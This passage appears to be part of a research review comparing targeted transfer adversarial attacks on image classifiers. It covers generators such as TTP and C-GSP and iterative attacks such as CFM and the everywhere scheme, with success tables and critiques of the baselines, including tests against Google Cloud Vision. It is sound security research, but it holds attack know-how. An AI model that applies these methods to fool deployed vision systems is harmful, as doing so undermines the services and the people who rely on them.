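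The other 12 points probably come from the distorted copies and the smoothing. The team says all settings except the loss match TTP's, but doesn't say whether CE was applied to the distorted copies as well as the originals. If it was, this experiment is close to the missing control for GAP, which would be a CE generator trained with TTP's distortions. GAP's scores also come from another group's training run, so implementation differences could explain some of the difference in scores.

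Weng's team almost certainly copied TTP's scores from Naseer and colleagues, since the two sets match to the second decimal place for every network, with both source pools. The 3.7-point gap between CE and TTP is therefore hard to interpret. With only ten target classes and two separate implementations, it could easily change in a repeat. CE at T = 5 beats TTP by 10.5 points on average and by at least 8.5 on each victim, a lead that is much harder to dismiss.

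Naseer and colleagues blamed poor transfer on losses that rely on a classifier's class boundaries. The result counts against this explanation, because CE at T = 5 relies only on those boundaries and transferred better than their alternative. It also shows that a generator doesn't need images of the target class during training. ResNet50 had already learned the class from labelled photographs, and its gradients could pass that information to the generator. Distribution matching still has the advantage of working with a surrogate trained on unlabelled images, where there is no target score to raise, but this experiment doesn't test that.

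These results cover only ordinary victim models. Weng's team didn't test their generators on the VGG16 trained on restyled photographs, where the matching loss alone had clearly beaten GAP and CDA, so distribution matching may still matter more for victims that are harder to attack.

### Why dividing by five helps a generator

In an iterative attack, taking the sign of the gradient removes most of the effect of its size. Naseer and colleagues trained their generators with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor would matter little there too. But a generator's gradient adds up contributions from a batch of images, so images with larger gradients have more influence on the update.

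In the two-class example, the slope of the CE loss with respect to the margin is (1 − p)/T, where p is the target-class probability after rescaling. The slope at a margin of 0 is about 11,000 times the slope at a margin of 10 when T = 1, but only about four times when T = 5. A generator trained with plain CE therefore learns almost entirely from images that it hasn't pushed securely into the target class, while one trained at T = 5 also keeps learning from images that it has. This may explain why temperature raised success even on the surrogate, from 97.15% to 99.18%.

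This may also explain why plain CE is a much worse choice for an iterative attack than for a generator. An iterative attack works on one image, so once CE saturates on that image, the gradients are too small to improve the attack much. A generator trains on many images, and while it still fails on nearly 3% of them, some always produce large gradients.

TTP's loss reaches its minimum when the surrogate responds to the altered images as it does to real fire trucks, so it doesn't reward making an image look more like a fire truck to the surrogate than a real photograph does. CE at T = 5 still rewards a wider margin beyond that point. This difference could explain why CE at T = 5 outperforms TTP, but no one has tested that directly.

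Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because margin calibration prevents it completely and still did 4 points worse than T = 5. This may be because margin calibration divides by the gap between the top two scores, so an image with a near-tie gets a very large gradient and can dominate its batch. Signed steps would remove most of that problem, and the two corrections perform about equally well in iterative attacks from ResNet50. The margin is harder to use as an explanation for angle calibration's success, since angle calibration never directly rewards a larger margin.

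### The same corrections in iterative attacks

Weng's team also ran each loss for 300 steps on the ImageNet-compatible images at ε = 16, with momentum, diverse input and translation invariance. The table gives targeted success rates (%), averaged over five runs.

| Loss | ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | ResNet50 → VGG16 | DenseNet121 → ResNet50 | VGG16 → DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 → DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
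| CE | 42.7 | 29.1 | 18.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Logit | 71.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| CE, T = 5 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 47.5 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| CE, T = 10 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 49.3 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| CE, T = 100 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 44.7 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| Margin | 76.5 | 65.7 | 47.2 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Angle | 77.2 | 65.2 | 47.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| T = 5 + Angle | 82.4 | 72.2 | 61.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

At T = 100, CE performs almost exactly like the logit attack, as the derivation predicts. For the three pairs above with ResNet50 or DenseNet121 as the surrogate, T = 5 beats plain CE by 29 to 37 points and the logit attack by about 4 to 6. Adding angle calibration improves these results further, and the combination beats the logit attack by more than 18 points from DenseNet121 to ResNet50.

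VGG16 is an exception. Iterative attacks that use it as the surrogate work best at T = 50 or with margin calibration, while T = 5 almost halves the logit attack's success and angle calibration nearly eliminates it. Weng's team found that shallower networks generally need a higher temperature, with the best overall results at T = 10 for ResNet18 and T = 20 for VGG19. The team trained generators only against ResNet50. The two losses that worked best for those generators, T = 5 and angle calibration, are the same two that did poorly in iterative attacks from VGG16. It is unknown whether they would also do poorly in a generator trained against VGG16.

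However, the failure may depend on the rest of the attack. Object-based diverse input (ODI) pastes the image onto a 3D object and renders it from a different viewpoint at each step. With VGG16 as the source model, ODI with the logit loss averaged 37.7% over nine victim models, and replacing that loss with CE at T = 5 raised the average to 41.9%.

The choice of target matters less at T = 5 than with plain CE. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, T = 5 beat the logit loss at every target rank tested, by 91.3% to 83.7% for the second-ranked label and 58.8% to 52.4% for the last-ranked. Margin calibration fell to 23.0% for the last-ranked label. The same test casts doubt on Zhao, Liu and Larson's finding that CE beat the logit loss, 89.9% to 83.8%, when the target was the second-ranked label. In the repeat, CE reached only 77.4%. The logit figures in the two studies agree to within 2 points at every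 rank, so the discrepancy is in the CE results.

The corrections made no clear difference outside the usual set of networks. On 100 images sent to Google Cloud Vision, the logit attack succeeded on 16, CE at T = 5 on 15 and margin calibration on 12. For transfer between vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, no loss achieved a success rate above 2.2%.

Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, tested the earlier corrections on a wider set of networks and found smaller gains. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the logit loss averaged 34.8% over sixteen networks, including ResNet50 itself, and CE at T = 5 averaged 37.3%. They acknowledge that choosing a correction for each surrogate makes the method less practical. Their replacement calculates a divisor for each image from how far the top score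 is above the mean and how spread out the scores are. It averaged 37.8%, half a point more than T = 5. Used with clean feature mixup, it brought a larger gain, from 58.2% to 62.4%.

### Whether the generators regain their lead

From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, CE at T = 5 reached 90.55% success when used to train a generator and 77.8% in an iterative attack. The generator was tested on ten target classes and the iterative attack on the competition's more varied targets. In Zhao, Liu and Larson's tests, the logit attack's success was 3.4 points lower on the more varied targets. If the same is roughly true of the T = 5 attack, the generator would still lead by about 9 points, more than TTP's 3.7-point lead over the logit attack. A better loss may therefore have restored some of the advantage that generators lost to longer iterative runs, at least for one surrogate at ε = 16. Weng's team didn't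 test ε = 8, where TTP had fallen behind.

That estimate compares a generator with a fairly basic iterative attack. Weng and colleagues later combined their normalised loss with a stronger form of diverse input and a version of feature mixing that first removes the dominant component of the clean features. This iterative attack reached 95.9% on the competition images when transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, higher than the angle-calibrated generator's 93.62% on the ten easier classes.

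## Later comparisons by the authors of each kind of attack

Since 2021, most comparisons of generators and iterative attacks have appeared in papers that introduce a new attack, so the researchers proposing that attack also chose the baselines and test conditions. The four researchers who wrote *Two Heads Are Better Than One* have twice compared improved iterative attacks with generators, using ResNet50 as the surrogate. Papers that introduce new generators usually also test iterative attacks, but rarely the strongest available.

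### Fine-tuned attacks against TTP and C-GSP

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares its fine-tuning method, AaF, with two generators. One is TTP, and the other is C-GSP, which Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, designed to cover several target classes with one network. A small mapping network turns the target label into a vector, and the generator attaches this vector to every position of the image's feature map. The generator's output f then gives the perturbation:

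δ = ε · tanh(f)

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation stays within the budget without clipping. Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), drawing random target classes for each batch of images.

The C-GSP paper tested its attack on the 1,000 competition images, with each of eight classes as the target and ε = 16. Targeted success on six undefended victims averaged 51.1% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 47.0% with a ResNet-152. A second test used the competition's own targets and 20 generators that covered 50 classes each, and the average with Inception-v3 fell to 29.1%.

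For the comparison with AaF, Zeng's team downloaded the ten TTP generators that Naseer and colleagues released for ResNet50 and trained a ten-class C-GSP. They applied AaF to four iterative attacks: the logit attack, Weng's calibrated loss (Margin), the self-universality attack (SU), and SupHigh, an earlier attack by Zeng that also lowers the scores of other labels that the surrogate ranks high. The table gives targeted success rates (%) at ε = 16 and then at ε = 8, and its last column leaves out Inception-v3.

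| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | Average | Without Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit + AaF | 23.2 / 2.7 | 78.8 / 44.8 | 75.2 / 44.4 | 59.1 / 30.6 | 77.0 / 44.6 |
| Margin + AaF | 22.6 / 2.8 | 79.8 / 44.1 | 76.4 / 44.9 | 59.6 / 30.6 | 78.1 / 44.5 |
| SupHigh + AaF | 24.4 / 3.7 | 80.5 / 48.3 | 77.7 / 47.1 | 60.9 / 33.0 | 79.1 / 47.7 |
| SU + AaF | 23.3 / 3.9 | 79.3 / 45.1 | 75.7 / 45.5 | 59.4 / 31.5 | 77.5 / 45.3 |
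| TTP | 39.8 / 5.7 | 79.5 / 38.6 | 75.4 / 44.2 | 64.9 / 29.5 | 77.5 / 41.4 |
| C-GSP | 30.1 / 0.4 | 67.5 / 8.3 | 57.0 / 10.2 | 51.5 / 6.3 | 62.3 / 9.3 |

At ε = 16, TTP leads the best iterative attack by 4 points on average, but this lead comes entirely from Inception-v3, where TTP is 15 points ahead. SupHigh does slightly better than TTP on the other two victim models. Without Inception-v3, TTP averages 77.5% and the four iterative attacks average between 77.0% and 79.1%, which is effectively a tie given only ten target classes.

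At ε = 8, every attack nearly always fails on Inception-v3, so the ranking depends on the other two victims. On those two, SupHigh leads TTP by 6.3 points and the logit attack leads TTP by 3.2, almost all of it from DenseNet121. The 2021 comparison at this budget had the same pattern, and the plain logit attack did about as well there as the fine-tuned version does here.

The 2021 comparison left unclear whether Zhao, Liu and Larson retrained TTP for ε = 8. Zeng's team used the same ten downloaded generators at both budgets, so they must have just clipped the output more tightly for the smaller one. Their TTP scores at ε = 8 are within 3 points of those from 2021, which makes it more likely that Zhao, Liu and Larson also clipped the output instead of retraining. If so, neither study shows how well a generator trained for ε = 8 would do.

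Halving the budget cuts C-GSP's average success to about an eighth of its earlier value and TTP's to just under half. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* repeats Zhao, Liu and Larson's explanation that generators rely on visible patterns of the target class. Yang and colleagues had found such patterns in C-GSP's output. They stretched each perturbation to the full range of pixel values and gave it to other networks without the photograph. Three networks gave the target class a mean confidence of 0.35 to 0.46, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from a 10-step momentum attack. A similar measurement for TTP and a converged logit attack would show whether the attacks with the clearest patterns lose the most success when the budget is halved. It's unclear whether Zeng's team retrained C-GSP for ε = 8 or just scaled its output down.

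### Resizing and feature mixing on Inception-v3

Iterative attacks do badly on Inception-v3 partly because of how they resize the image. In *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) ran the logit attack for 300 steps from ResNet50 at ε = 16, with the competition's targets. With diverse input (DI), the attack succeeded on 9.2% of images against Inception-v3. Resized diverse input (RDI) raised this to 30.7%. RDI enlarges and pads the image at every step, where DI does so at only 70% of steps, and then shrinks it back to its original size. With object-based diverse input, the attack succeeded on 65.9% of images.

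The iterative attacks in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* all start from ordinary DI. Their 15-point deficit on Inception-v3 may therefore reflect that choice more than any limit of optimising one image at a time.

Byun and colleagues also introduced clean feature mixup (CFM), which makes the perturbation compete with features from unaltered photographs. It works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of unaltered photographs through the surrogate and store their features at the deeper layers.
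2. At each step of the attack, let each of these layers mix features with a probability of 0.1.
3. When a layer mixes, assign each altered image the stored features of a random photograph from the batch and blend the two.

If f holds the altered image's current features and c the stored ones, the layer passes on

f′ = (1 − α) ⊙ f + α ⊙ c

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and α is a random weight between 0 and 0.75, drawn separately for each channel. Stored features from the same photograph pull the surrogate's answer back towards the true label, and features from another photograph pull it towards another class. To succeed despite both, the attack has to use a wider range of features. With RDI, CFM reached 65.5% on Inception-v3, 90.3% on DenseNet121 and 84.7% on VGG16.

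Zeng's team doesn't class CFM as a strictly simple iterative attack because it uses other images, but most of its strength doesn't depend on them. Byun and colleagues attacked ten difficult victim models, using a lightly adversarially trained ResNet50 as the surrogate. CFM had an average success rate of 61.9%, and a version that mixed in only the attacked photograph's own clean features averaged 55.7%. Admix, which blends other photographs into the pixels, reached 37.0%. CFM worked about as well with batches of five images as with batches of thirty, and the images don't have to show the target class, so it needs far less data than TTP, which uses 50,000 source images.

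### Attacking blocks together with the whole image

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, argue that targeted attacks often fail because the victim looks for the target class in a different part of the image from the surrogate. Their remedy is to put evidence for the target in many places at once. Each step works as follows:

1. Apply DI to the current image and divide the result into a 4×4 grid.
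2. Choose nine of the sixteen blocks at random. For each one, make a copy of the image that keeps only that block and fills the rest with the dataset's average colour.
3. Attack these nine copies and the whole image towards the same target label, then use the combined gradient to update the image.

To test the explanation, they used heatmaps of the image regions that support the target label. With VGG16 as the surrogate, they measured the share of the victim's highlighted region that the surrogate's region covered, averaged over 200 images. The scheme raised this share from 38% to 65% for ResNet50 and from 25% to 50% for Inception-v3. Enlarging the surrogate's region would also raise the share, so the result shows that the scheme spreads the evidence as intended but doesn't prove that the wider coverage causes the better transfer.

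With 200 steps, ε = 16 and the competition's targets, the scheme improved all six iterative attacks tested. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the logit attack's average success rate over four victim models rose from 38.6% to 49.7%, and CFM's rose from 60.9% to 69.8%. On 100 images sent to Google Cloud Vision, with a lightly adversarially trained ResNet50 as the surrogate, the scheme raised the logit attack's successes from 6 to 11 and CFM's from 26 to 47. That test didn't include a generator.

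They switched to the ten target classes of the 10-Targets protocol for the comparison with generators. The table gives targeted success rates (%) for attacks transferred from ResNet50 at ε = 16. Every iterative attack in it uses the everywhere scheme. Swin is a vision transformer.

| Attack | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 63.3 | 58.8 | 15.1 | 23.6 | 40.2 |
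| Logit | 83.1 | 74.0 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 53.9 |
| Margin | 83.3 | 75.4 | 23.4 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| SupHigh | 87.5 | 85.5 | 19.0 | 39.4 | 57.9 |
| SU | 83.1 | 74.0 | 24.7 | 36.7 | 54.6 |
| CFM | 93.7 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| TTP | 79.5 | 75.4 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 59.8 |
| C-GSP | 67.5 | 57.0 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 47.3 |

CFM beats TTP by at least 14 points on every victim. The other five iterative attacks average lower than TTP because they do worse on Inception-v3 and Swin, although four of them beat it on DenseNet121. The generators' scores are identical to those in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* for the three victims that appear in both studies, so the two papers report the same test of the generators.

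### Ten views per step and other differences

The everywhere scheme computes gradients for ten images at each step, while the same attack without it uses one. Extra copies alone can change the ranking of two attacks, so a fair control would average the baseline's gradient over ten random copies of the whole image. Zeng and colleagues don't report this control, but another of their experiments partly replaces it. With a 3×3 grid, the attack still has ten views but uses all nine blocks at every step. It transferred less well than with finer grids, where the choice of blocks changes from step to step, so the number of views can't explain the whole benefit.

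CFM probably doesn't need the extra views to beat TTP. Zeng's team ran each attack with the everywhere scheme on both sets of targets, and the averages were 3 to 6 points higher on the ten classes than on the other set. If the difference is similar without the scheme, plain CFM would average about 65% on the ten classes, compared with 59.8% for TTP.

Their version of CFM also seems weaker than the original. From ResNet50 to Inception-v3, they report 41.4% for plain CFM, compared with 65.5% in the original paper, although the two groups' results for the logit attack with DI are almost identical, at 9.1% and 9.2%. The weaker version probably uses DI instead of RDI, and it stops after 200 steps, although Byun and colleagues found that CFM takes longer than other attacks to level off. The original CFM averaged 80.2% on Inception-v3, DenseNet121 and VGG16, where TTP averaged 64.9% on easier targets.

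With the same adjustment, the plain logit attack scores about 43%, roughly 17 points behind TTP. Zhao, Liu and Larson found the two attacks nearly level from ResNet50 at ε = 16, but they tested only DenseNet121 and a VGG16 as victims. In the random-target test by Zeng and colleagues, the logit attack reached only 9.1% on Inception-v3 and 13.4% on Swin. The near tie in 2021 therefore depended on the choice of victims, and TTP keeps a substantial lead over the plain logit attack on networks less like the surrogate.

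Zeng's team had little reason to train a rival's generator as carefully as its authors would. This isn't a concern for TTP at ε = 16, because Naseer and colleagues trained the generators themselves. The available results give no clear sign that C-GSP was poorly trained. In the test by Zeng's team, it scored 67.5% on DenseNet121 and 57.0% on VGG16. Yang and colleagues, testing from ResNet-152, reported 64.2% on a DenseNet and 45.9% on VGG16. C-GSP did worse on Inception-v3, at 30.1% against their 37.7%. This is only a rough check, because the surrogates and target classes differ.

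A larger problem is that neither study includes the strongest generators trained against ResNet50. Weng's angle-calibrated generators exceeded 93% on DenseNet121 and VGG19. That is level with CFM and the everywhere scheme on DenseNet121, and above CFM's 90.0% on VGG16. CFM's lead over TTP therefore doesn't extend to generators in general, at least on those types of network. Weng's team didn't test Inception-v3 or Swin, where CFM's advantage over the other iterative attacks is largest.

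### Iterative baselines in newer generator papers

In *AIM*, Li, Ma and Jiang (2025) give the generator a second input, a photograph of the target class, which adjusts the generator's features as it alters the source image. They tested the attack on three target classes. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it averaged 61.5% over ten networks, including the surrogate, compared with 42.6% for TTP and 19.6% for DI-FGSM, the better of the two iterative baselines.

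They don't give a step count for either baseline, but they report that PGD takes 0.54 seconds per image. That is enough time for about 30 steps at the speed of Yang and colleagues' 300-step logit attack on a ResNet-152. This is only weak evidence that the PGD baseline stopped early, because the hardware and network may differ. The 42-point margin over DI-FGSM has much the same weakness as the iterative results that Naseer and colleagues reported in 2021.

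Two other recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained diffusion model to move the photograph part of the way towards noise, then a fine-tuned copy of the model to turn the result into an altered image. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces TGAF, which uses a diffusion model to turn a text description of the target class into a two-dimensional array that guides the generator. During training, TGAF also masks random blocks of the perturbation so that the remaining parts alone carry enough evidence for the target.

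The table lists the iterative attacks in each paper's main targeted comparison.

| Study | New generator | Iterative baselines | Steps | ε | Converged logit attack | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | C-GSP | Variants of MIM and DIM, logit | 10 for MIM, 20 for DIM, 300 for logit | 16 | Yes | No |
| Li, Ma and Jiang | AIM | PGD, DI-FGSM | Not given | 16 | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Dual-Flow | Variants of MIM and DIM, logit, SU | Logit scores nearly match Yang's 300-step run | 16 | Yes, apparently reused | No |
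| Liu, Peng and colleagues | TGAF | Logit, SU, CFM + everywhere | Not given; official code | 16 | Yes, apparently reused | Yes |

Only TGAF's comparison includes CFM. The next table shows its results (%), averaged over six convolutional victims and three transformers, for eight target classes. CGNC, from *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024), is a generator that receives the target class as text embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

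| Attack | Inception-v3 → convolutional | Inception-v3 → transformers | ResNet-152 → convolutional | ResNet-152 → transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3.2 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| SU | 4.3 | 0.6 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| CFM + everywhere | 42.4 | 16.9 | 54.7 | 35.9 |
| C-GSP | 51.1 | 27.8 | 47.0 | 26.8 |
| CGNC | 52.8 | 35.1 | 58.4 | 44.8 |
| TGAF | 68.9 | 46.3 | 64.3 | 48.6 |

Chen and colleagues report even higher averages for Dual-Flow on the same convolutional victims, 74.0% from Inception-v3 and 70.8% from ResNet-152. Both new generators beat the logit attack alone by more than 50 points. TGAF beats CFM with the everywhere scheme on convolutional victims by 26.5 points from Inception-v3 and 9.6 points from ResNet-152.

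### A logit result reused since 2022

The logit attack's scores from ResNet-152 are suspiciously low. TGAF's comparison gives it 12.7% on DenseNet-121, while several groups have measured about 70% from ResNet50 to the same network. Liu, Peng and colleagues say that they reproduced all baselines with official code and weights. Yet for the seven older networks, their C-GSP scores match those Yang and colleagues published, and the logit scores differ in only three places, although Yang and colleagues list the DenseNet victim as DenseNet-201, not DenseNet-121. These scores were almost certainly carried over from one paper to the next.

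The transformer results, which the older paper doesn't contain, support the same conclusion. In TGAF's comparison, the logit attack from ResNet-152 scores higher on Visformer, a transformer hybrid (21.3%), than on DenseNet-121 (12.7%). When Zeng and colleagues ran it from ResNet50, it scored 16.0% on Visformer and 70.0% on DenseNet121. The most likely explanation is that the older scores come from a different ResNet-152 or a less effective implementation. Either way, they are a poor basis for claims about how much generators outperform the logit attack when the surrogate is a ResNet.

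The low scores from Inception-v3 are more credible. Byun and colleagues measured 5.0% on DenseNet121 and 2.9% on VGG16 with the logit attack and DI, and Zhao, Liu and Larson's results were similarly low. The CFM baseline also looks sound, since it reached 42.3% on DenseNet-121 in TGAF's comparison and 40.3% in Zeng's own test with harder targets. TGAF outscores CFM by more than 17 points on every victim when both attacks use Inception-v3 as the source, and a poorly run baseline is unlikely to explain that gap.

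With ResNet-152 as the source model, TGAF's lead depends more on particular victim models. GoogLeNet accounts for half of the total lead on convolutional networks, and without it the average lead drops from 9.6 to 5.7 points. ViT-B accounts for almost three-quarters of the lead on transformers.

TGAF and CGNC also use information about the target class from large pretrained models. CFM and C-GSP don't, so C-GSP is a better match for CFM in this respect. On convolutional victims, C-GSP leads CFM with the everywhere scheme by 8.7 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but trails it by 7.7 with ResNet-152. The ranking reverses similarly on transformers.

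The choice of surrogate can also change how the generators rank. In Zeng's tests, TTP was well ahead of C-GSP with ResNet50 as the surrogate. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, TTP averaged 31.1% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 20 points below C-GSP, but it led by 62.0% to 37.7% from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3. Naseer and colleagues did not use Inception-v3 as a surrogate in their main experiments, so a rival group probably trained the TTP generators for it, and poor training could explain part of the reversal.

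## A common benchmark of 2026

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, without proposing one of their own. In their targeted tests, the best iterative attack, which was designed for untargeted use, beat the best generator by 16 points on average. But they compare attacks only within categories, and several of their scores suggest that conditions differed between categories.

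### Setup and measure of success

The benchmark uses the 1,000 competition images, resized from 299 to 224 pixels, with ε = 16 and a step size of 1.6. Targeted iterative attacks run for 300 steps. The default surrogate is ResNet50, and the other undefended networks are VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The benchmark also includes five defended victims.

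The paper's formula for success counts any label other than the true one, but its targeted tables must count only the attacker's chosen label. One defended network, trained on adversarial examples, misclassifies at least 38% of images under every untargeted attack, even the weakest, so it apparently gets many of these images wrong without any attack. The reported success rates of targeted attacks on this network are at most 0.3%, except for OPS, and a count of all errors could hardly be that low. OPS's high scores on defended networks look more like counts of all errors.

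Wang and colleagues average each attack's success rate over all 13 networks, including the surrogate and the defended victims. The self-universality attack (SU) averages 10.8%, compared with 8.7% for IDAA, which mixes parts of the image and adapts its step size by region. But SU's average comes mostly from its 100% success on the surrogate. On the seven unseen, undefended networks, IDAA averages 11.3% and SU 5.4%.

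The table gives targeted success rates (%) and ranks the attacks by their average over those seven networks. "Input" attacks transform the image before computing the gradient, while "objective" attacks change the loss or the features used to compute it. An asterisk marks attacks designed for untargeted use.

| Attack | Category | Average of the seven | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | ResNet50 |
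|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T* | Input | 77.6 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 88.6 | 41.5 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 84.3 | 100.0 |
| M3D | Generator | 61.9 | 89.2 | 59.0 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 76.4 | 60.5 | 88.5 |
| Everywhere | Input | 54.0 | 64.2 | 44.5 | 72.7 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 99.8 |
| CFM | Objective | 47.6 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 62.9 | 21.6 | 38.1 | 63.7 | 46.0 | 99.1 |
| TTP | Generator | 36.6 | 71.8 | 32.8 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 12.6 | 47.8 | 30.5 | 71.1 |
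| AIM | Generator | 28.7 | 51.6 | 15.7 | 43.3 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 40.4 | 24.6 | 69.4 |
| BSR* | Input | 27.0 | 27.2 | 15.1 | 25.9 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 55.8 | 29.2 | 100.0 |
| DeCoWA* | Input | 25.9 | 20.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 7.2 | 26.7 | 58.3 | 31.5 | 100.0 |
| OPS* | Input | 23.7 | 19.7 | 27.3 | 26.0 | 13.0 | 20.8 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 84.4 |
| ODI | Input | 21.9 | 21.3 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 16.7 | 40.2 | 16.9 | 98.8 |
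| STM* | Input | 15.1 | 14.9 | 19.6 | 16.4 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 28.2 | 14.5 | 99.9 |
| Logit | Objective | 14.6 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 24.7 | 10.5 | 57.2 |
| Logit margin | Objective | 14.4 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 17.1 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 24.3 | 8.8 | 56.5 |
| IDAA | Input | 11.3 | 19.4 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
| FFT | Objective | 9.2 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 19.1 | 7.4 | 97.3 |
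| Po-Trip | Objective | 6.4 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 13.9 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| SU | Input | 5.4 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.6 | 4.3 | 100.0 |
| BFA* | Objective | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 24.8 |
| ILPD* | Objective | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 14.2 |

L2T (Learn to Transform) learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. It beats M3D, the best generator, on every unseen network except VGG-16. M3D beats the everywhere attack and CFM on every unseen network except PiT.

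*Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black Box Targeted Attacks* (2023) introduced M3D. The paper derives a bound in which an attack's error on an unseen network depends mainly on its error on the surrogates and the largest disagreement among them. M3D therefore trains its generator against two discriminators and minimises the largest disagreement between them. TTP trains against a single fixed network, so M3D's 25-point lead over TTP may come from the second discriminator as well as the new loss.

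Generators lose more of their success on transformers than iterative attacks do. The generator M3D averages 76.0% on the three unseen convolutional networks and 51.3% on the four transformers, while the iterative attack L2T falls only from 82.8% to 73.7%. TTP, another generator, and CFM, another iterative attack, are close on the convolutional networks, at 52.3% and 54.7%, but TTP falls to 24.7% on transformers and CFM to 42.4%. A test on convolutional victims alone would make generators look stronger than they do here.

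### Newer attacks that score below older ones

In their untargeted tests, Wang and colleagues found that several later attacks didn't beat an older one called variance tuning, which averaged 52.7%. For example, AI-FGTM averaged 36.3% and AdaMSI-FGM 39.9%. Some newer input transformations also failed to beat DEM, an early attack that averages gradients over several resized copies of the image.

Wang and colleagues attribute such results to papers that left out relevant baselines. They also object that some papers compared a new input transformation only with attacks that change the gradient update, which usually transfer less well. Attacks that average gradients over many copies of the image pose another problem because they require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues ask future studies to report how much, but they don't report it in their own tables.

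The targeted results contain similar cases. FFT, published in 2024, scores below the 2021 logit attack on all seven unseen networks. AIM, the newest of the three generators, scores the lowest. Li, Ma and Jiang had reported that AIM led TTP by 19 points, with a different surrogate and only three target classes, but in the benchmark, TTP leads by 8 points. The change of surrogate and targets could explain the reversal, but AIM's lead isn't robust to such changes.

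Some of the benchmark's conclusions don't match its tables. Wang and colleagues call the everywhere attack the state of the art among input transformations on nearly all networks, yet L2T beats it on all seven unseen victims, by 16 to 35 points. They also conclude that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform those designed for untargeted ones, but the four targeted ones average 23%, compared with 34% for the five untargeted ones. The untargeted ones are strong attacks chosen for reference, though, so they aren't a representative sample.

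The paper also concludes that attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on the final scores, and it cites CFM, FFT and Po-Trip as examples of feature attacks. Of the three, only CFM supports the claim. FFT and Po-Trip both score below the logit attack on every unseen network, and Po-Trip is a poor example of a feature attack because it computes its loss from the final class scores.

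### Doubts about the iterative baselines

The logit attack's scores are hard to reconcile with earlier work. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that it had a 100% success rate on its own surrogate, but in the benchmark it succeeds on ResNet50 for only 57.2% of images. Its success rate on VGG-16 is 22.8%, compared with about 62% in several earlier studies, but its 19.4% on Inception-v3 is about twice the earlier figure.

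Different ResNet50 weights might explain the higher score on Inception-v3, which a simple failure to converge would not. Wang and colleagues recommend torchvision's newer weights, and a logit attack on a network trained with stronger augmentation could behave quite differently. Stronger input transformations during the attack could also lower success on the surrogate while helping transfer. Whatever the cause, TTP's 22-point lead over the logit attack is weak evidence that generators outperform converged iterative attacks.

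Po-Trip has the opposite pattern, with 100% success on the surrogate and only 5.0% on VGG-16. Zhao, Liu and Larson had measured 34.4% for Po-Trip after 300 steps with diverse input (DI), though their VGG16 had batch normalisation. By default, Wang and colleagues run input and objective attacks on the loop with momentum, unless a method changes the optimisation. If they ran Po-Trip without DI, its low score is unsurprising, because momentum alone barely helps targeted transfer. The same may be true of FFT, whose result depends heavily on the attack that supplies its starting image.

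CFM may have had an advantage over these attacks. Byun and colleagues define its full algorithm with resized diverse input, momentum and translation invariance. If the benchmark kept all three, CFM's lead over Po-Trip comes from better input transformations as well as feature mixing.

The everywhere scheme also needs a base attack, which the paper doesn't name. In Zeng and colleagues' test on ten fairly easy target classes, only the version built on CFM exceeded 25% on Inception-v3 or 40% on Swin. The benchmark's version reaches 44.5% and 54.7%, so it may also have used CFM. If so, its 6-point lead over plain CFM measures what the scheme adds.

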